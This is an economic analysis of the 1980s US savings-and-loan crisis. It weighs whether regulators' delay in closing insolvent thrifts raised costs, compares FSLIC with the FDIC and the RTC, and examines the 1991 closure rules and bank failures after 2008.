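A thrift that cannot earn its way back safely has a reason to take large risks. Suppose the thrift with $110 million of liabilities moves half its assets into a property venture. The venture has a one-in-four chance of gaining $25 million and a three-in-four chance of losing $20 million. Leaving aside interest and running costs, the results in millions of dollars are:

| | Assets | Owners' net worth | FSLIC's loss on closing |
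|---|---|---|---|
| No gamble | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Gamble succeeds | 125 | 15 | 0 |
| Gamble fails | 80 | 0 | 30 |
| Average result of gambling | 91.25 | 3.75 | 22.5 |

The venture loses $8.75 million on average, yet the owners gain $3.75 million because FSLIC bears the losses. Owners with $20 million of net worth would refuse it, because their stake would fall to $11.25 million on average. If they had only $5 million, they would accept, since their stake would rise to an average of $7.5 million. So owners can have an incentive to take such gambles before their thrift is insolvent.

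Garcia's figures for September 1986 are consistent with gambling by insolvent thrifts. These thrifts had 5.1 percent of their assets in loans for buying and developing land, compared with 2.1 percent at well-capitalized thrifts. The insolvent thrifts also held more direct investments and fewer mortgages. But risky loans may have made some of them insolvent, and figures from a single date cannot show whether the risk-taking or the insolvency came first.

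Not every weak thrift gambled. Gan (2004) studied thrifts in Texas and found that those with good investment opportunities chose safe strategies, while those with few took extreme risks.

The main argument that waiting paid off rests on this kind of restraint. Benston and Carhill (1992), in *FSLIC forbearance and the thrift debacle*, studied thrifts' financial reports from 1985 to 1989. According to their critics Kane and Yu, they argued that many troubled thrifts avoided excessive risks and that forbearance proved profitable for taxpayers. Thomson describes their finding more mildly, saying that forbearance was not particularly costly.

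Waiting could still have cost a lot even though most thrifts showed restraint, because a few reckless ones could lose so much. Empire Savings grew so much in two years that it could lose as much money as 23 thrifts of its original size. Thrifts that failed later in the decade had, as a group, more than doubled their assets between 1982 and 1985.

### What became of the weak thrifts of 1982

From December 1982 to September 1986, GAO followed every thrift that began the period either insolvent under GAAP or with net worth between zero and 3 percent of assets. Falling interest rates and an economic recovery during those years favoured the bet on waiting.

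| Position in September 1986 | Insolvent in 1982 | Barely solvent in 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Net worth above 3 percent | 30 | 280 |
| Net worth from 0 to 3 percent | 35 | 280 |
| Insolvent | 80 | 186 |
| Merged, closed or reorganized | 77 | 170 |
| Total | 222 | 916 |

GAO counted a thrift as fully recovered if it had net worth above 3 percent and was making a profit. By that standard, 25 of the 222 insolvent thrifts (11 percent) had recovered, as had 255 of the 916 weak ones. Another 32 of the insolvent thrifts had net worth below minus 3 percent and were still losing money.

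Waiting accounts for only part of the recoveries. Among the insolvent thrifts that survived, average GAAP net worth rose by 5.4 percent of assets. About two-fifths of that rise came from new stock and other paid-in capital, and a strict regulator would also have let a thrift stay open if it could raise new capital.

Later follow-ups found much the same. DeGennaro and Thomson describe Patricia Rudolph's study of 237 thrifts that were insolvent at the end of 1982. Five years later, 68 of them were solvent. DeGennaro, Thomson and a colleague also traced the 300 largest thrifts with net worth below 5 percent in 1979. Ten years later, only 39 were above 5 percent.

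These counts show that recovery was uncommon, but not whether waiting lost money. That depends on the size of the gains and losses, since a few large recoveries could make up for many small failures, and one failure like Empire's could cancel out many recoveries.

### Three estimates in dollars

Philip Bartholomew's 1991 study for the Congressional Budget Office covered 1,130 thrifts that the government closed or sold between 1980 and 1990, or expected to in 1991. He compared what each one cost with an estimate of what it would have cost to close or sell it when its tangible net worth first fell below zero. The difference came to $66 billion in 1990 dollars. American Banker's *Conservatorship Does More Harm Than Good* reported that this was more than half of the $127 billion total.

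In his data, thrifts resolved in 1982 had been insolvent by tangible capital for 13 months on average, and resolving them cost 4.6 percent of their assets. For those resolved in 1988, the figures were 42 months and 31 percent.

DeGennaro and Thomson tracked the 952 thrifts that fell short of their capital standards in December 1979 and were still independent a year later. They estimated the market value of each thrift's assets and debts at the end of 1979 and found that all but 55 were insolvent. Closing them in 1980 would have cost $8.4 billion, including $0.7 billion for legal and administrative expenses.

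By July 1992 the government had closed 361 of these thrifts directly, at a cost of $49.7 billion, or $20.3 billion when discounted to mid-1980 at Treasury interest rates. On these figures, waiting cost about $12 billion in 1980 money, or about $5.6 billion if prompt closure would have cost $14.7 billion, the highest estimate. Neither figure includes the cost of another 103 thrifts from the group that merged into outside institutions that later failed.

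The third estimate assesses the effect of waiting year by year. Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC*, valued every thrift's assets and debts at the end of each year from 1985 to 1988, and again in September 1989. They discounted the payments a thrift could expect, using the returns well-capitalized thrifts earned on similar assets. At the end of 1986 they found 1,194 thrifts insolvent at market value, more than twice as many as under GAAP.

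Kane and Yu then asked what FSLIC would have paid to deal with all the insolvent thrifts immediately, and what it would have paid a year later. The later bill includes a charge for capital. A thrift with $100 million of assets and $110 million of debts can stay open only because FSLIC's guarantee takes the place of the missing $10 million. Kane and Yu treat the guarantee as a $10 million investment by FSLIC and charge 20 percent a year for it, which they consider a conservative estimate of the return on something so risky. Over four years, the charge for all the insolvent thrifts comes to about $35 billion.

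| Insolvent thrifts at the end of | Cost of closing at once, $bn | Cost a year later, $bn | Charge for capital in later cost, $bn | Gain from waiting, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 83.7 | 93.5 | 6.4 | −9.8 |
| 1986 | 108.3 | 92.6 | 9.1 | 15.7 |
| 1987 | 88.6 | 100.7 | 9.2 | −12.1 |
| 1988 | 96.2 | 67.2 | 10.1 | 29.0 |

Waiting a year thus appears to have paid off twice and lost money twice. The gain for 1988 is doubtful because the follow-up covers only nine months and leaves out resolution costs for 281 thrifts the government had taken over. Kane and Yu conclude that the policy was costly overall because FSLIC dealt with so few thrifts when their condition improved.

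### Why the estimates disagree

Studying only the thrifts that failed can overstate the cost of waiting. Suppose ten thrifts each have a $10 million shortfall, and five later recover while the other five fall to a shortfall of $20 million. Closing all ten at the start would have cost $100 million, and closing the five failures later also costs $100 million, so waiting cost nothing before interest. But if we looked only at the five failures, waiting would seem to have doubled their cost from $50 million to $100 million. Bartholomew's sample has this bias because it leaves out insolvent thrifts that recovered. DeGennaro and Thomson avoid it by choosing their thrifts before anyone knew which would fail.

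Delaying a payment saves interest, and an estimate of what waiting cost should account for that. Suppose a thrift would have cost $10 million to close in 1982 and cost $20 million in 1989. If the government had borrowed the $10 million at 9 percent, it would have owed about $18 million by 1989, so waiting cost about $2 million. Adjusting only for inflation, at 4 percent a year, turns the $10 million into about $13 million and puts the cost of waiting at about $7 million. Bartholomew adjusted for inflation but not for interest, so his $66 billion is too high for this reason as well.

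DeGennaro and Thomson's result is less sensitive to the interest rate. Their discounting cut the later bill by 59 percent. To bring the bill down to the cost of prompt closure, the government would have needed to earn roughly 20 percent a year on the money it had not yet spent.

How costly waiting looks depends on the starting date. Closing thrifts at the end of 1979 looks cheap partly because interest rates had not yet peaked. By 1982 they had. Kane put FSLIC's shortfall that year at $100 billion, and at 9 percent interest that debt would have grown to about $200 billion by 1990. The eventual clean-up cost about $160 billion. On this rough comparison, waiting from 1982 looks like a good bet.

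But FSLIC could have benefited from falling rates without leaving the old owners in charge. It could have taken over the thrifts, held their mortgages until prices recovered, and then sold them. DeGennaro and Thomson note that the government would then have kept the gains. The likely fall in rates was a good reason to avoid selling mortgages in 1982, but it did little to justify letting insolvent thrifts raise new deposits for property development.

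Closing a thrift also costs money for lawyers, administration and hurried sales. DeGennaro and Thomson allowed 0.5 percent of assets for legal and administrative costs, while Kane and Yu's main estimate of net disposal costs is 9 percent. The 952 thrifts had about $140 billion of assets. At 9 percent, closing them in 1980 would have cost about $20.2 billion instead of $8.4 billion. That is almost exactly the present value of the later closures, so the $12 billion cost of waiting would disappear.

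The lower figure, 0.5 percent, is probably closer for 1980, when most thrifts held ordinary home mortgages that borrowers were still paying. The 9 percent figure comes from a study of bank failures in the later 1980s, and the cost of those failures may include losses on bad loans. The 0.5 percent figure seems much too low for the late 1980s. At that rate, FSLIC could have dealt with all its insolvent thrifts for about $50 billion in any of its last four years, which Kane and Yu call implausible given what the clean-up later cost.

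Waiting left FSLIC with the further losses and gave the owners part of the gains. If the invented thrift's net worth recovers from minus $21 million to plus $5 million, FSLIC is spared a $21 million loss and the owners keep the other $5 million. If it sinks to minus $40 million instead, FSLIC bears the whole additional loss. Kane and Yu's figures show the same split of gains in 1987, when 367 insolvent thrifts recovered. Their net worth improved by $16 billion, of which $7.7 billion reduced FSLIC's exposure and $8.3 billion went to the owners. A private insurer would have demanded shares in the thrifts in return for waiting.

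Kane and Yu's 20 percent charge is a reasonable price for FSLIC to have asked in advance. It works less well for measuring afterwards what waiting cost, because investors want a high return from risky businesses to make up for the ones that fail, and the next year's figures already include the losses from those failures. Without the charge, and with a year's interest at 8 percent added to the cost of closing at once, the losses for 1985 and 1987 become gains of $3 billion to $4 billion.

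Those gains leave out thrifts that became insolvent during the year, which had a combined shortfall of $10.4 billion in 1986 and $23.5 billion in 1988. Insolvent thrifts reduced the profits of sound ones by offering high rates to attract deposits and charging too little for loans. If this competition caused even a third of the new shortfalls, waiting lost money in both cases.

Waiting also did harm that did not appear in FSLIC's accounts. DeGennaro and Thomson cite an estimate that the overbuilding of commercial property, to which forbearance contributed, wasted $124 billion to $150 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the thrift insurance failure as a whole reduced output by $200 billion between 1981 and 1990. The two figures overlap, and neither isolates the effect of delay. But comparing closure costs alone probably makes waiting look better than it was.

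### Whether it was too late by 1986

Lawrence White, a former member of the Bank Board, wrote in 1991 that by 1986 it was too late for FSLIC to cut its losses by much. If he was right, the Board's reluctance to close more thrifts in 1987 did little harm, and most of the avoidable damage had happened earlier.

Kane and Yu dispute that waiting was a fair bet, but some of their evidence supports it. During 1987, 740 of the thrifts that had been insolvent at the end of 1986 stayed open and insolvent, and their combined shortfall grew by $8.3 billion. Thrifts that recovered nearly offset this by reducing FSLIC's exposure by $7.7 billion. Kane and Yu accept that keeping thrifts open through 1987 may have paid off under some assumptions, but they find that continuing into 1988 was a mistake at every constant disposal rate they tried.

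Losses rose in 1988. Brumbaugh, Carron and Litan (1989) report that the 364 insolvent thrifts still open that December had lost $14.8 billion during the year on $113.5 billion of assets. That is 13 percent of assets, compared with an annual rate of 5 percent for insolvent thrifts in late 1986. Their GAAP net worth averaged minus 11.6 percent of assets, so interest on their existing shortfall accounts for only about $1 billion of the 1988 loss.

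The savings from closing these thrifts in 1986 would have depended on when the money was lost. If a thrift made a bad property loan in 1984 and wrote it off in 1988, closing it in 1986 would have revealed the loss sooner without preventing much of it. The growth limits of 1985 had already restrained the most reckless lending, so a good part of the losses recorded in 1988 probably came from loans made before then. White was therefore largely right about the size of the bill, but his point does not justify the delay before 1986, when thrifts made many of the loans that later failed.

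### Losses that waiting could cure

Waiting could plausibly reverse a thrift's losses on old low-rate mortgages, provided interest rates fell, the thrift was close enough to solvency to survive, and it did not gamble in the meantime.

When a developer stops repaying a $100 million loan, the thrift is left with an unfinished office building worth perhaps $40 million. Lower interest rates do little to reduce that loss. If the thrift pays 8 percent for its funds, the building's value must rise 8 percent a year, after upkeep and taxes, for waiting to be as good as selling now. GAO reported in 1987 that bad assets were at least as likely to get worse as to improve, particularly at thrifts with poor managers or fraud.

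The argument for waiting had been reasonable for the mortgages of 1982, but it did not apply to the bad loans that were the main problem by 1987. Many thrifts had made those loans while regulators were giving them time for interest rates to fall.

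## Whether money or closure rules made insurers act sooner

FSLIC's record alone doesn't show why failed thrifts stayed open, because the fund was short of money in the same years that its officials were reluctant to close thrifts. Other deposit insurers had more money or stricter rules, so comparing them with FSLIC gives a rough test. If lack of money was the obstacle, a well-funded insurer should close failed institutions promptly. If officials were unwilling, for example because they feared blame, as Kane argued, a well-funded insurer should also wait, and only a rule limiting officials' discretion should speed up closures. If either obstacle was enough to cause delay, as Thomson thought, neither money nor rules would achieve much alone.

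### Savings banks with a solvent insurer

The closest comparison is with mutual savings banks, which were mostly in the Northeast and had trustees but no shareholders. Like thrifts, they had put household savings into long-term, fixed-rate mortgages and bonds, so the same rise in interest rates hurt them. But the FDIC insured most of them, and its fund held about $10 billion in 1980.

Savings banks lost nearly $3.3 billion on their operations from 1980 to 1982, according to the FDIC's *The Mutual Savings Bank Crisis*. In 1978 the agency had started to consider what it would do if a large savings bank failed, and by 1980 it had a team planning for many failures. In November 1981 it arranged for a stronger bank to take over Greenwich Savings Bank in New York, at an estimated cost of $465 million, more than the reported cost of all its previous bank failures combined. Ten more mergers followed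 within a year. The 11 banks had nearly $15 billion of assets and cost the FDIC about $1.8 billion.

Most of these deals used an income maintenance agreement. Suppose a failing savings bank has $100 million of mortgages that earn 8 percent, while savings banks on average pay 11 percent for their money. The FDIC pays the buyer the $3 million difference each year, plus perhaps $1 million for running costs. If the average cost of money falls to 7 percent, the mortgages earn enough to cover both interest and running costs, and the FDIC pays nothing. The FDIC needed little cash at the start and kept the benefit of any fall in rates, whereas the owners kept part of that benefit when FSLIC left an insolvent thrift open.

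The FDIC was slightly quicker than FSLIC at first. Its mergers in 1981 and 1982 covered about 9 percent of the assets of the savings banks it insured, while thrifts that failed in those years held about 6 percent of their industry's assets. Counting the mergers that cost FSLIC nothing would narrow the gap. In 1983 and 1984, after interest rates had fallen, the FDIC also began to wait, even though it was solvent. The shares in those years were about 2 percent for savings banks and 3 percent for thrifts.

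The FDIC used net worth certificates, which an October 1982 law authorized. Like FSLIC's certificates, they raised an institution's reported capital without a cash payment, and the FDIC's history describes the program as a form of forbearance. Twenty-nine savings banks with about $40 billion in assets took part, around a quarter of the industry.

The FDIC was much stricter than the Bank Board about which troubled institutions could stay open and what they could do in the meantime. A savings bank qualified only if mismanagement had not caused its recent losses and it still held a substantial share of home mortgages. It had to submit a business plan and a two-year budget, and it could not merge or change its ownership without permission. Examiners watched it closely and did not let it try to grow out of its problems.

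Of the 29 banks, 22 returned to profit without further help, though two of these failed years later. The other seven needed assistance that cost less than $420 million, or 4.1 percent of their assets, compared with 12 percent for the savings banks the FDIC had dealt with before the program. The FDIC acknowledges that falling interest rates account for much of the improvement. Thrifts also benefited from falling rates, but many of them used the time to make property loans.

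The comparison suggests that supervision mattered more than the speed of closure. It is weaker evidence about the effect of money, because the FDIC was not as rich as its accounts implied. Many savings banks' assets would have sold for 25 to 30 percent less than the banks owed. If a third of the industry had been like this, the shortfall would have been about $13 billion, more than the FDIC's entire fund. The FDIC also had the same budgetary reason as FSLIC to avoid paying cash, and the Treasury shared its concern.

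Savings banks were also easier to restrain. They had no shareholders who could profit from a successful gamble, and when the FDIC arranged a merger for a failing bank, it made the senior managers and most trustees leave. Even so, some of the merged banks later converted to shareholder ownership and took new risks. Five banks that came out of the early mergers failed in 1991 and 1992. By the FDIC's figures, those failures cost $2.2 billion, as much as all 17 savings bank mergers from 1981 to 1985. The FDIC attributes them to what the banks did after they gained wider powers.

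The FDIC's treatment of commercial banks is better evidence that money helped. The FDIC had 90 insolvent banks in mid-1988 and told GAO that within six months 70 of them had closed, merged, become solvent again or had a rescue pending (GAO, *Troubled Financial Institutions*, 1989). About 350 insolvent thrifts were still open at the end of 1988, even though that was FSLIC's busiest year. The FDIC also gave some weak banks time to rebuild their capital, but only if they were solvent, and it removed them from the program if they did not follow their plans.

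The FDIC had $18.3 billion of reserves at the end of 1987, when FSLIC had a deficit of nearly $14 billion. But the FDIC also had a much smaller backlog of insolvent institutions. Using GAAP, GAO counted only five insolvent commercial banks at the end of 1982 and 66 at the end of 1987. Prompt closure probably helped keep those numbers low, but so did the fact that commercial banks had made 30-year fixed-rate loans less heavily than thrifts, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

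### Runs on the Ohio and Maryland funds

In March 1985 the failure of Home State Savings Bank wiped out its Ohio insurer. Depositors at other thrifts with the same insurer realized that their own accounts were no longer protected, and they rushed to withdraw their money. Within days Governor Richard Celeste had closed about 70 thrifts, and most could reopen only after they obtained federal insurance or found a buyer. In May a similar run began in Maryland, where the governor limited withdrawals to $1,000 a month at about 100 thrifts.

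The alarm also spread to states with no failures. In Massachusetts, all members of a separate fund that insured savings banks applied for federal insurance in 1985, and the FDIC had admitted them all by late 1986.

Like FSLIC, these insurers had too little money, but their depositors forced them to act. Most of FSLIC's depositors stayed, probably because they expected the federal government to pay, and officials worked to maintain that belief. When a state governor suggested that depositors might get an IOU for part of their money, M. Danny Wall, Gray's successor as chairman of the Bank Board, told Time that FSLIC would never pay less than the full insured amount.

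A shortage of money therefore leads to long delay only if depositors believe someone else will cover the shortfall; otherwise it leads to a run. The runs in Ohio and Maryland brought quick action, but not the kind an insurer would choose, since it also shut depositors of sound thrifts out of their accounts. The runs also don't show that state funds with more money would have acted sooner. Ohio's officials had left Home State alone in 1980, when stopping its risky loans would have cost little.

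### What changed when Congress paid

Regulators began taking over insolvent thrifts in February 1989, six months before Congress provided the money to close them. President Bush had asked the FDIC to lead the effort. FDIC chairman L. William Seidman told the Senate that month that his teams had taken control of 36 thrifts and expected to be in more than 200 within weeks (Seidman (1989), in *Resolution of the Problems of the Savings and Loan Industry*). The teams would limit growth, look for fraud and work out what each thrift had lost. But he called this "a holding action only" and said that nothing of major substance could happen until Congress acted.

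In February 1989 the government still lacked the money to close the failed thrifts, yet it could take control of them from the people running them. This weakens the claim that lack of money forced FSLIC to leave thrifts in the hands of their old managers. The government had enough staff to take control partly because the FDIC and other agencies lent theirs. It could not stop the interest on deposits, however, and Seidman put the insolvent thrifts' operating losses at about $200 million a month.

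The Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of August 1989 abolished both FSLIC and the Bank Board. The FDIC took over insuring thrifts through a new fund, separate from the one for banks. A temporary agency, the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC), took on the failed thrifts. It began with $50 billion to cover losses and eventually received $105 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Resolution Trust Corporation* (2008).

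By the end of 1991 the RTC had resolved 584 thrifts, or about 20 a month. At the 1987 rate of 59 failures a year, FSLIC would have needed almost ten years to do the same. The RTC's pace of about 240 a year was much closer to that of 1988, when 190 thrifts failed. But FSLIC paid for most of the 1988 cases with notes and guarantees. The RTC could pay the losses in cash, so it did not have to shape every deal around what it could afford.

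Deposit rates are another way to see what the money changed. In 1989 the Dallas Fed, the Federal Reserve's regional bank for Texas, described troubled institutions that still attracted insured deposits by paying up to several percentage points more than Treasury securities. Sound Texas institutions had to pay an extra half a percentage point. On $100 million of deposits, that came to $500,000 a year, as much as the entire profit of the invented thrift before its troubles.

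The extra interest on insolvent thrifts' deposits stopped rising when Congress provided the money. That timing fits the view that depositors had demanded higher rates because they doubted FSLIC's guarantee. But the government was also taking over the thrifts that bid most aggressively for deposits, which would lower rates in Texas even if nobody had doubted the guarantee. Both effects required money or official control, so neither supports the view that the fund's condition was irrelevant.

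### When the RTC ran out of money

The RTC provides the best test of whether money mattered, because Congress repeatedly cut off its funds while its powers and task stayed much the same. Davison (2006), in *The Resolution Trust Corporation and Congress, 1989–1993*, reports that Congress ended its 1990 session without approving more money for losses. In January 1991 Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady warned that the RTC would have to stop closing thrifts by the end of February, and that one quarter's delay could add $750 million to $850 million to the cost. The House rejected four versions of a funding bill in one day that March before Congress agreed on $30 billion.

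That money lasted until the autumn. On October 10 the RTC took 14 larger thrifts and many small ones off its schedule because it could not pay for them. It resolved 232 thrifts that year instead of the planned 268, and GAO's *Resolution Trust Corporation* (1992) cites the funding disruptions and economic conditions as reasons for the shortfall.

In November 1991 Congress provided another $25 billion, but let the RTC use it only until April 1, 1992. The agency could not complete enough sales in four months to spend it all, and Davison reports that it used $6.7 billion. On the day of the deadline, the House voted 298 to 125 against letting it spend the rest. American Banker's *Congress delays, the public pays* put the unused amount at $17 billion and reported a run the next day on a midwestern bank whose depositors had reportedly lost faith in deposit insurance.

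By the third quarter of 1992 the RTC had almost stopped resolving thrifts, and it did not resume until new money arrived in late 1993. At the end of March 1992 it had resolved 640 of the 711 thrifts it had taken over, leaving 71 waiting, and it continued to take over others. Officials had already acknowledged that these thrifts had failed and had removed their managers, so a wish to hide the failures cannot explain why resolutions nearly stopped.

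The RTC was willing to act but had no money because Congress refused to provide it. Davison blames the refusal partly on dissatisfaction with how the RTC sold property and supervised contractors. It was also an election year. Many Republicans opposed their own administration's request, and Democrats would not pass an unpopular bill without them.

The pause may not have cost much. Interest rates had fallen sharply, and in May 1992 the RTC's chief executive, Albert Casey, cut the estimated cost of the clean-up by $30 billion. The thrifts in government hands could no longer gamble. Some of the slowdown also occurred because fewer thrifts were close to failing. The episode is strong evidence that an insurer needs money to finish a closure, but we can learn little from it about how soon a funded insurer would start one.

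### The rules of 1991

The FDIC's fund for banks was in trouble by 1991 and ended the year insolvent by $7 billion, according to the FDIC's history of deposit insurance. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported fears that the thrift crisis was about to repeat itself. Congress responded with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act, which gave the insurer more money and limited regulators' freedom to delay action.

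The act sorts banks and thrifts into five groups by their capital. Regulators set most of the exact percentages in 1992. There are several measures, but the simplest is capital as a percentage of total assets:

| Group | Capital, percent of assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5 or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | 4 to 5 | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
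| Undercapitalized | Below 4 | Must submit a plan to restore capital; limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3 | Regulators must also act, for example by forcing a sale of shares or capping deposit rates |
| Critically undercapitalized | 2 or less, in tangible capital | Regulators must generally take it over within 90 days |

Regulators can delay the takeover if they and the FDIC agree in writing that another course would protect the fund better. In the 1980s, the Bank Board could leave a thrift alone without having to justify the delay.

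The hypothetical thrift started its bad year with $3 million of tangible capital and $103 million of tangible assets, a ratio of 2.9 percent. It was losing $4 million a year, so the ratio would have fallen to 2 percent after about three months. Regulators would have taken over the thrift about three months after that, while its tangible capital was still slightly above zero. Under the Bank Board's accounting, it could have stayed open for another year and a half.

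Even so, closing the thrift on time would have cost the insurer about $19 million, because the rule measures capital mainly from the books, which overstated the value of the old mortgages by $20 million. Waiting the extra 18 months would have raised the loss to about $25 million. The rule would have saved about $6 million, but most of the loss had occurred before the rule applied.

The second part of the act requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its fund least. Suppose paying off depositors would cost $21 million, a local bank would take over the failed bank if the FDIC paid it $18.5 million, and a large national bank would do so for $18 million. The FDIC must choose the national bank. The rule does not apply if senior officials decide that the cheapest method would endanger the financial system.

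The law article *Least Cost Resolution* (2024) criticizes this rule for ignoring competition, financial stability and access to banking. It also points out that nobody can predict the cost accurately, so a $500,000 difference in estimated cost might not be real. The rule did little to make regulators close banks sooner, because it governs how the FDIC deals with a bank after it fails.

The act also let the FDIC borrow up to $30 billion from the Treasury to cover losses, up from $5 billion, and required banks to repay the loans through their premiums. The FDIC no longer had to ask Congress for money each time its reserves ran low, provided its losses stayed within the limit and the banks could eventually pay for them.

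### A negative fund in 2009 and 2010

After the financial crisis of 2008, bank failures used up the FDIC's reserves, but regulators went on closing banks:

| Year | Banks that failed | Fund at end of year, $bn |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 3 | 52.4 |
| 2008 | 25 | 17.3 |
| 2009 | 140 | −20.9 |
| 2010 | 157 | −7.4 |
| 2011 | 92 | 11.8 |

The FDIC fund's balance was negative at the end of 2009 because the agency had set aside about $44 billion for expected failures. Without that reserve, the balance would have been about $23 billion. FSLIC had at first set aside only a small part of what its chairman expected failures to cost. Admitting a deficit early did not stop the FDIC from acting.

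The FDIC could keep paying because at the end of 2009 it made most banks pay more than three years of premiums in advance, which brought in about $46 billion. A bank that owed $1 million a year for the next three years would pay $3 million at once, list it as an asset, and deduct $1 million from that asset each year, so its reported capital would hardly change on the day it paid. The FDIC had the cash immediately but added each year's premium to the fund only as the bank used up the coverage it had paid for.

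FSLIC had counted its prepaid premiums as reserves, although it could not readily spend them. The FDIC spent the cash from its prepaid premiums and left them out of its fund balance.

The fund could also borrow from the Treasury. In May 2009 Congress raised the FDIC's borrowing limit from $30 billion to $100 billion, and allowed up to $500 billion until the end of 2010 if officials agreed it was necessary. The FDIC did not draw on this credit, but depositors and the officials deciding whether to close a bank knew the money was available.

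The closures of 2009 and 2010 show that an insurer with negative reserves can still close failed institutions, but not that FSLIC could have done the same. The prepayments imply premiums of about $14 billion a year, so the FDIC's deficit equaled roughly 18 months of premiums. FSLIC's final deficit equaled about 46 years of premiums. Thrifts in 1987 could not afford to rescue their insurer as solvent banks could in 2009.

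The episode also cannot show whether money or closure rules mattered more, because the FDIC had both. Officials had to close a bank that fell into the lowest capital group unless they made a case for delay, and the FDIC had the money to pay for the closure.

### How banks still failed late

Money and closure rules were not enough to keep the FDIC's losses low when banks failed after 2007. GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, reviewed the capital rules in 2011 and found that they had not prevented widespread losses. Every failed bank that had gone through the steps required when capital falls cost the fund money. Those losses were about the same share of assets as losses at failed banks that had never gone through the steps. Regulators had often spotted trouble well before failure, but they were inconsistent about when they took enforcement action.

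*When time is not on our side* (Cole and White, 2017) estimates how much a stricter closure rule could have saved on 433 commercial banks that regulators closed between 2007 and 2014. Its measures of capital deduct likely losses on loans that borrowers had stopped repaying, even if the bank had not yet recorded those losses. On average, regulators closed the banks 12 to 18 months after their capital fell below 2 percent by these measures. Closing them when they fell below that level could have saved as much as $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the $49.8 billion that the closures cost.

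That total is best read as an upper estimate because, like Bartholomew's study of thrifts, it leaves out institutions that recovered. Even if the total is wrong, a bank could be in serious trouble for a year or more before its official capital ratio required anyone to act.

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) explains how this can happen even when regulators follow the rule. Regulators usually close a bank because its book capital is too low, but book capital depends partly on the regulators, who can make a bank write down its bad loans. A bank might report $3 million of capital on $100 million of assets while holding a $10 million property loan that is worth only $6 million. The rule doesn't require a takeover if examiners accept the bank's figure, but if they insist on the $4 million write-down, the bank is insolvent by $1 million and has to close.

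The 1991 rules therefore moved some discretion from closing a bank to recognizing its losses. The researchers estimated the effect using differences in how strictly supervisors treated banks during the financial crisis. Stricter supervision made banks recognize more losses, lowered their book capital, and made closure more likely and faster. It also reduced the cost of their failures to the FDIC.

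Correia and colleagues also find that supervisors accurately foresee most bank failures, so ignorance is a poor explanation for most of the delay. Some delay may still have been deliberate and reasonable. A supervisor who expects a bank to fail cannot be certain, and forcing it to write down loans may cause it to fail when it would have survived if given time. The study supports the view that supervisors' willingness to act matters even when the insurer can pay, but it does not establish why some supervisors are more willing than others.

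Strictness also does harm outside the insurance fund, because banks under pressure lend less. *Supervision Matters* (Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute, 2026), a summary prepared for a conference on bank regulation, presents this as a drawback of earlier intervention. Research on the thrift crisis suggests that some of the lost lending would not have lasted. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares states where regulators were more and less lenient toward failing institutions in the 1980s. The more lenient states had more lending and property activity at first, but larger falls in credit, property and output after forbearance ended in 1989.

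## Why a body may not admit a failure it cannot pay for

The 1991 rules oblige officials to close a bank only after someone has recorded its losses. Officials can easily delay this recognition, meaning an official admission of a failure that obliges someone to respond. FSLIC had a reason to delay it because it could not afford to close the failed thrifts, and a body outside banking could have the same reason.

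The reasoning has four premises:

1. If the body recognizes the failure, it has to respond.
2. The response costs more than the body has.
3. Once others learn of the shortfall, the body suffers, perhaps by losing its powers or its existence.
4. If the body waits, the failure may shrink before anyone demands payment.

A body that cannot pay for a failure does better for itself by keeping quiet about it. This can be true even when delay raises the expected cost, because someone else will pay whatever the body cannot.

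The argument depends on all four premises. The FDIC suffered little harm from disclosing its deficit in 2009, for example, because it could still pay to close banks. Even when all four premises hold, they only tempt officials to hide the failure. Officials may resist out of duty, or because they expect the truth to come out anyway.

### An insurer with $6 billion and a bill for $25 billion

Suppose an insurer holds $6 billion and would have to pay $25 billion to close all its failed thrifts today, figures close to FSLIC's at the end of 1982. Suppose also that if it waits, there is a 30 percent chance that the bill will fall to $5 billion and a 70 percent chance that it will rise to $50 billion. The expected bill is then 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 50, or $36.5 billion, so waiting adds $11.5 billion on average.

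If the insurer's managers care only about its survival, they will wait anyway. Admitting the failure now would certainly end the insurer, because it cannot pay, while waiting gives it a 30 percent chance of surviving.

| | Insurer has left, $bn | Taxpayers pay, $bn |
|---|---|---|
| Admit the failure now | 0 | 19 |
| Wait, and the bill falls to 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Wait, and the bill rises to 50 | 0 | 44 |
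| Average result of waiting | 0.3 | 30.8 |

On average, waiting leaves the insurer $0.3 billion better off and taxpayers $11.8 billion worse off. The owners of an insolvent thrift face the same kind of choice when they consider a risky property venture. The insurer, like its thrifts, is gambling for recovery, and it can do so just by leaving them open while their owners gamble.

An insurer with $60 billion would survive either way, so it would close the thrifts now for $25 billion rather than wait and pay an average of $36.5 billion. An insurer with $30 billion has even more reason to close them now, because it can afford the $25 billion but not the $50 billion it might owe later. Both would make the better decision even if their managers were no more honest than the poor insurer's.

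If the chance of a good outcome were above about 56 percent, the expected bill after waiting would be less than $25 billion, and the insurer with $60 billion would wait too. Lack of money therefore changes the decision only when waiting raises the expected bill. If the poor insurer had just $4 billion, even the good outcome would ruin it, so its managers would gain only time by waiting and might as well ask for help. That may be part of why Edwin Gray did so in 1985.

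The example is harsher than FSLIC's real position in one respect, because admitting the deficit did not immediately end FSLIC. It survived for more than two years after GAO reported the deficit in May 1987, though its managers could not have been sure beforehand that it would.

### How to tell it from ignorance, bribery or doubt

A body that won't admit a failure because it cannot pay for it can look much like one that is ignorant, corrupt or honestly unsure. The difference lies in what would change its decision. If officials don't know about the failure, they need better information. If they are being bribed, the bribes have to stop. If they have reasonable doubts, they need stronger evidence, and a neutral expert who saw the same evidence would hesitate too. But if they are silent because they cannot pay, money alone should be enough to make them admit the failure, without any new information.

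Ignorance is a poor explanation for FSLIC's delay in closing failed thrifts, because the Bank Board had their accounts. The delay can be explained without bribery, since honest managers would have had the same reason to wait. Reasonable doubt explains much more of the delay in 1982 than in 1987.

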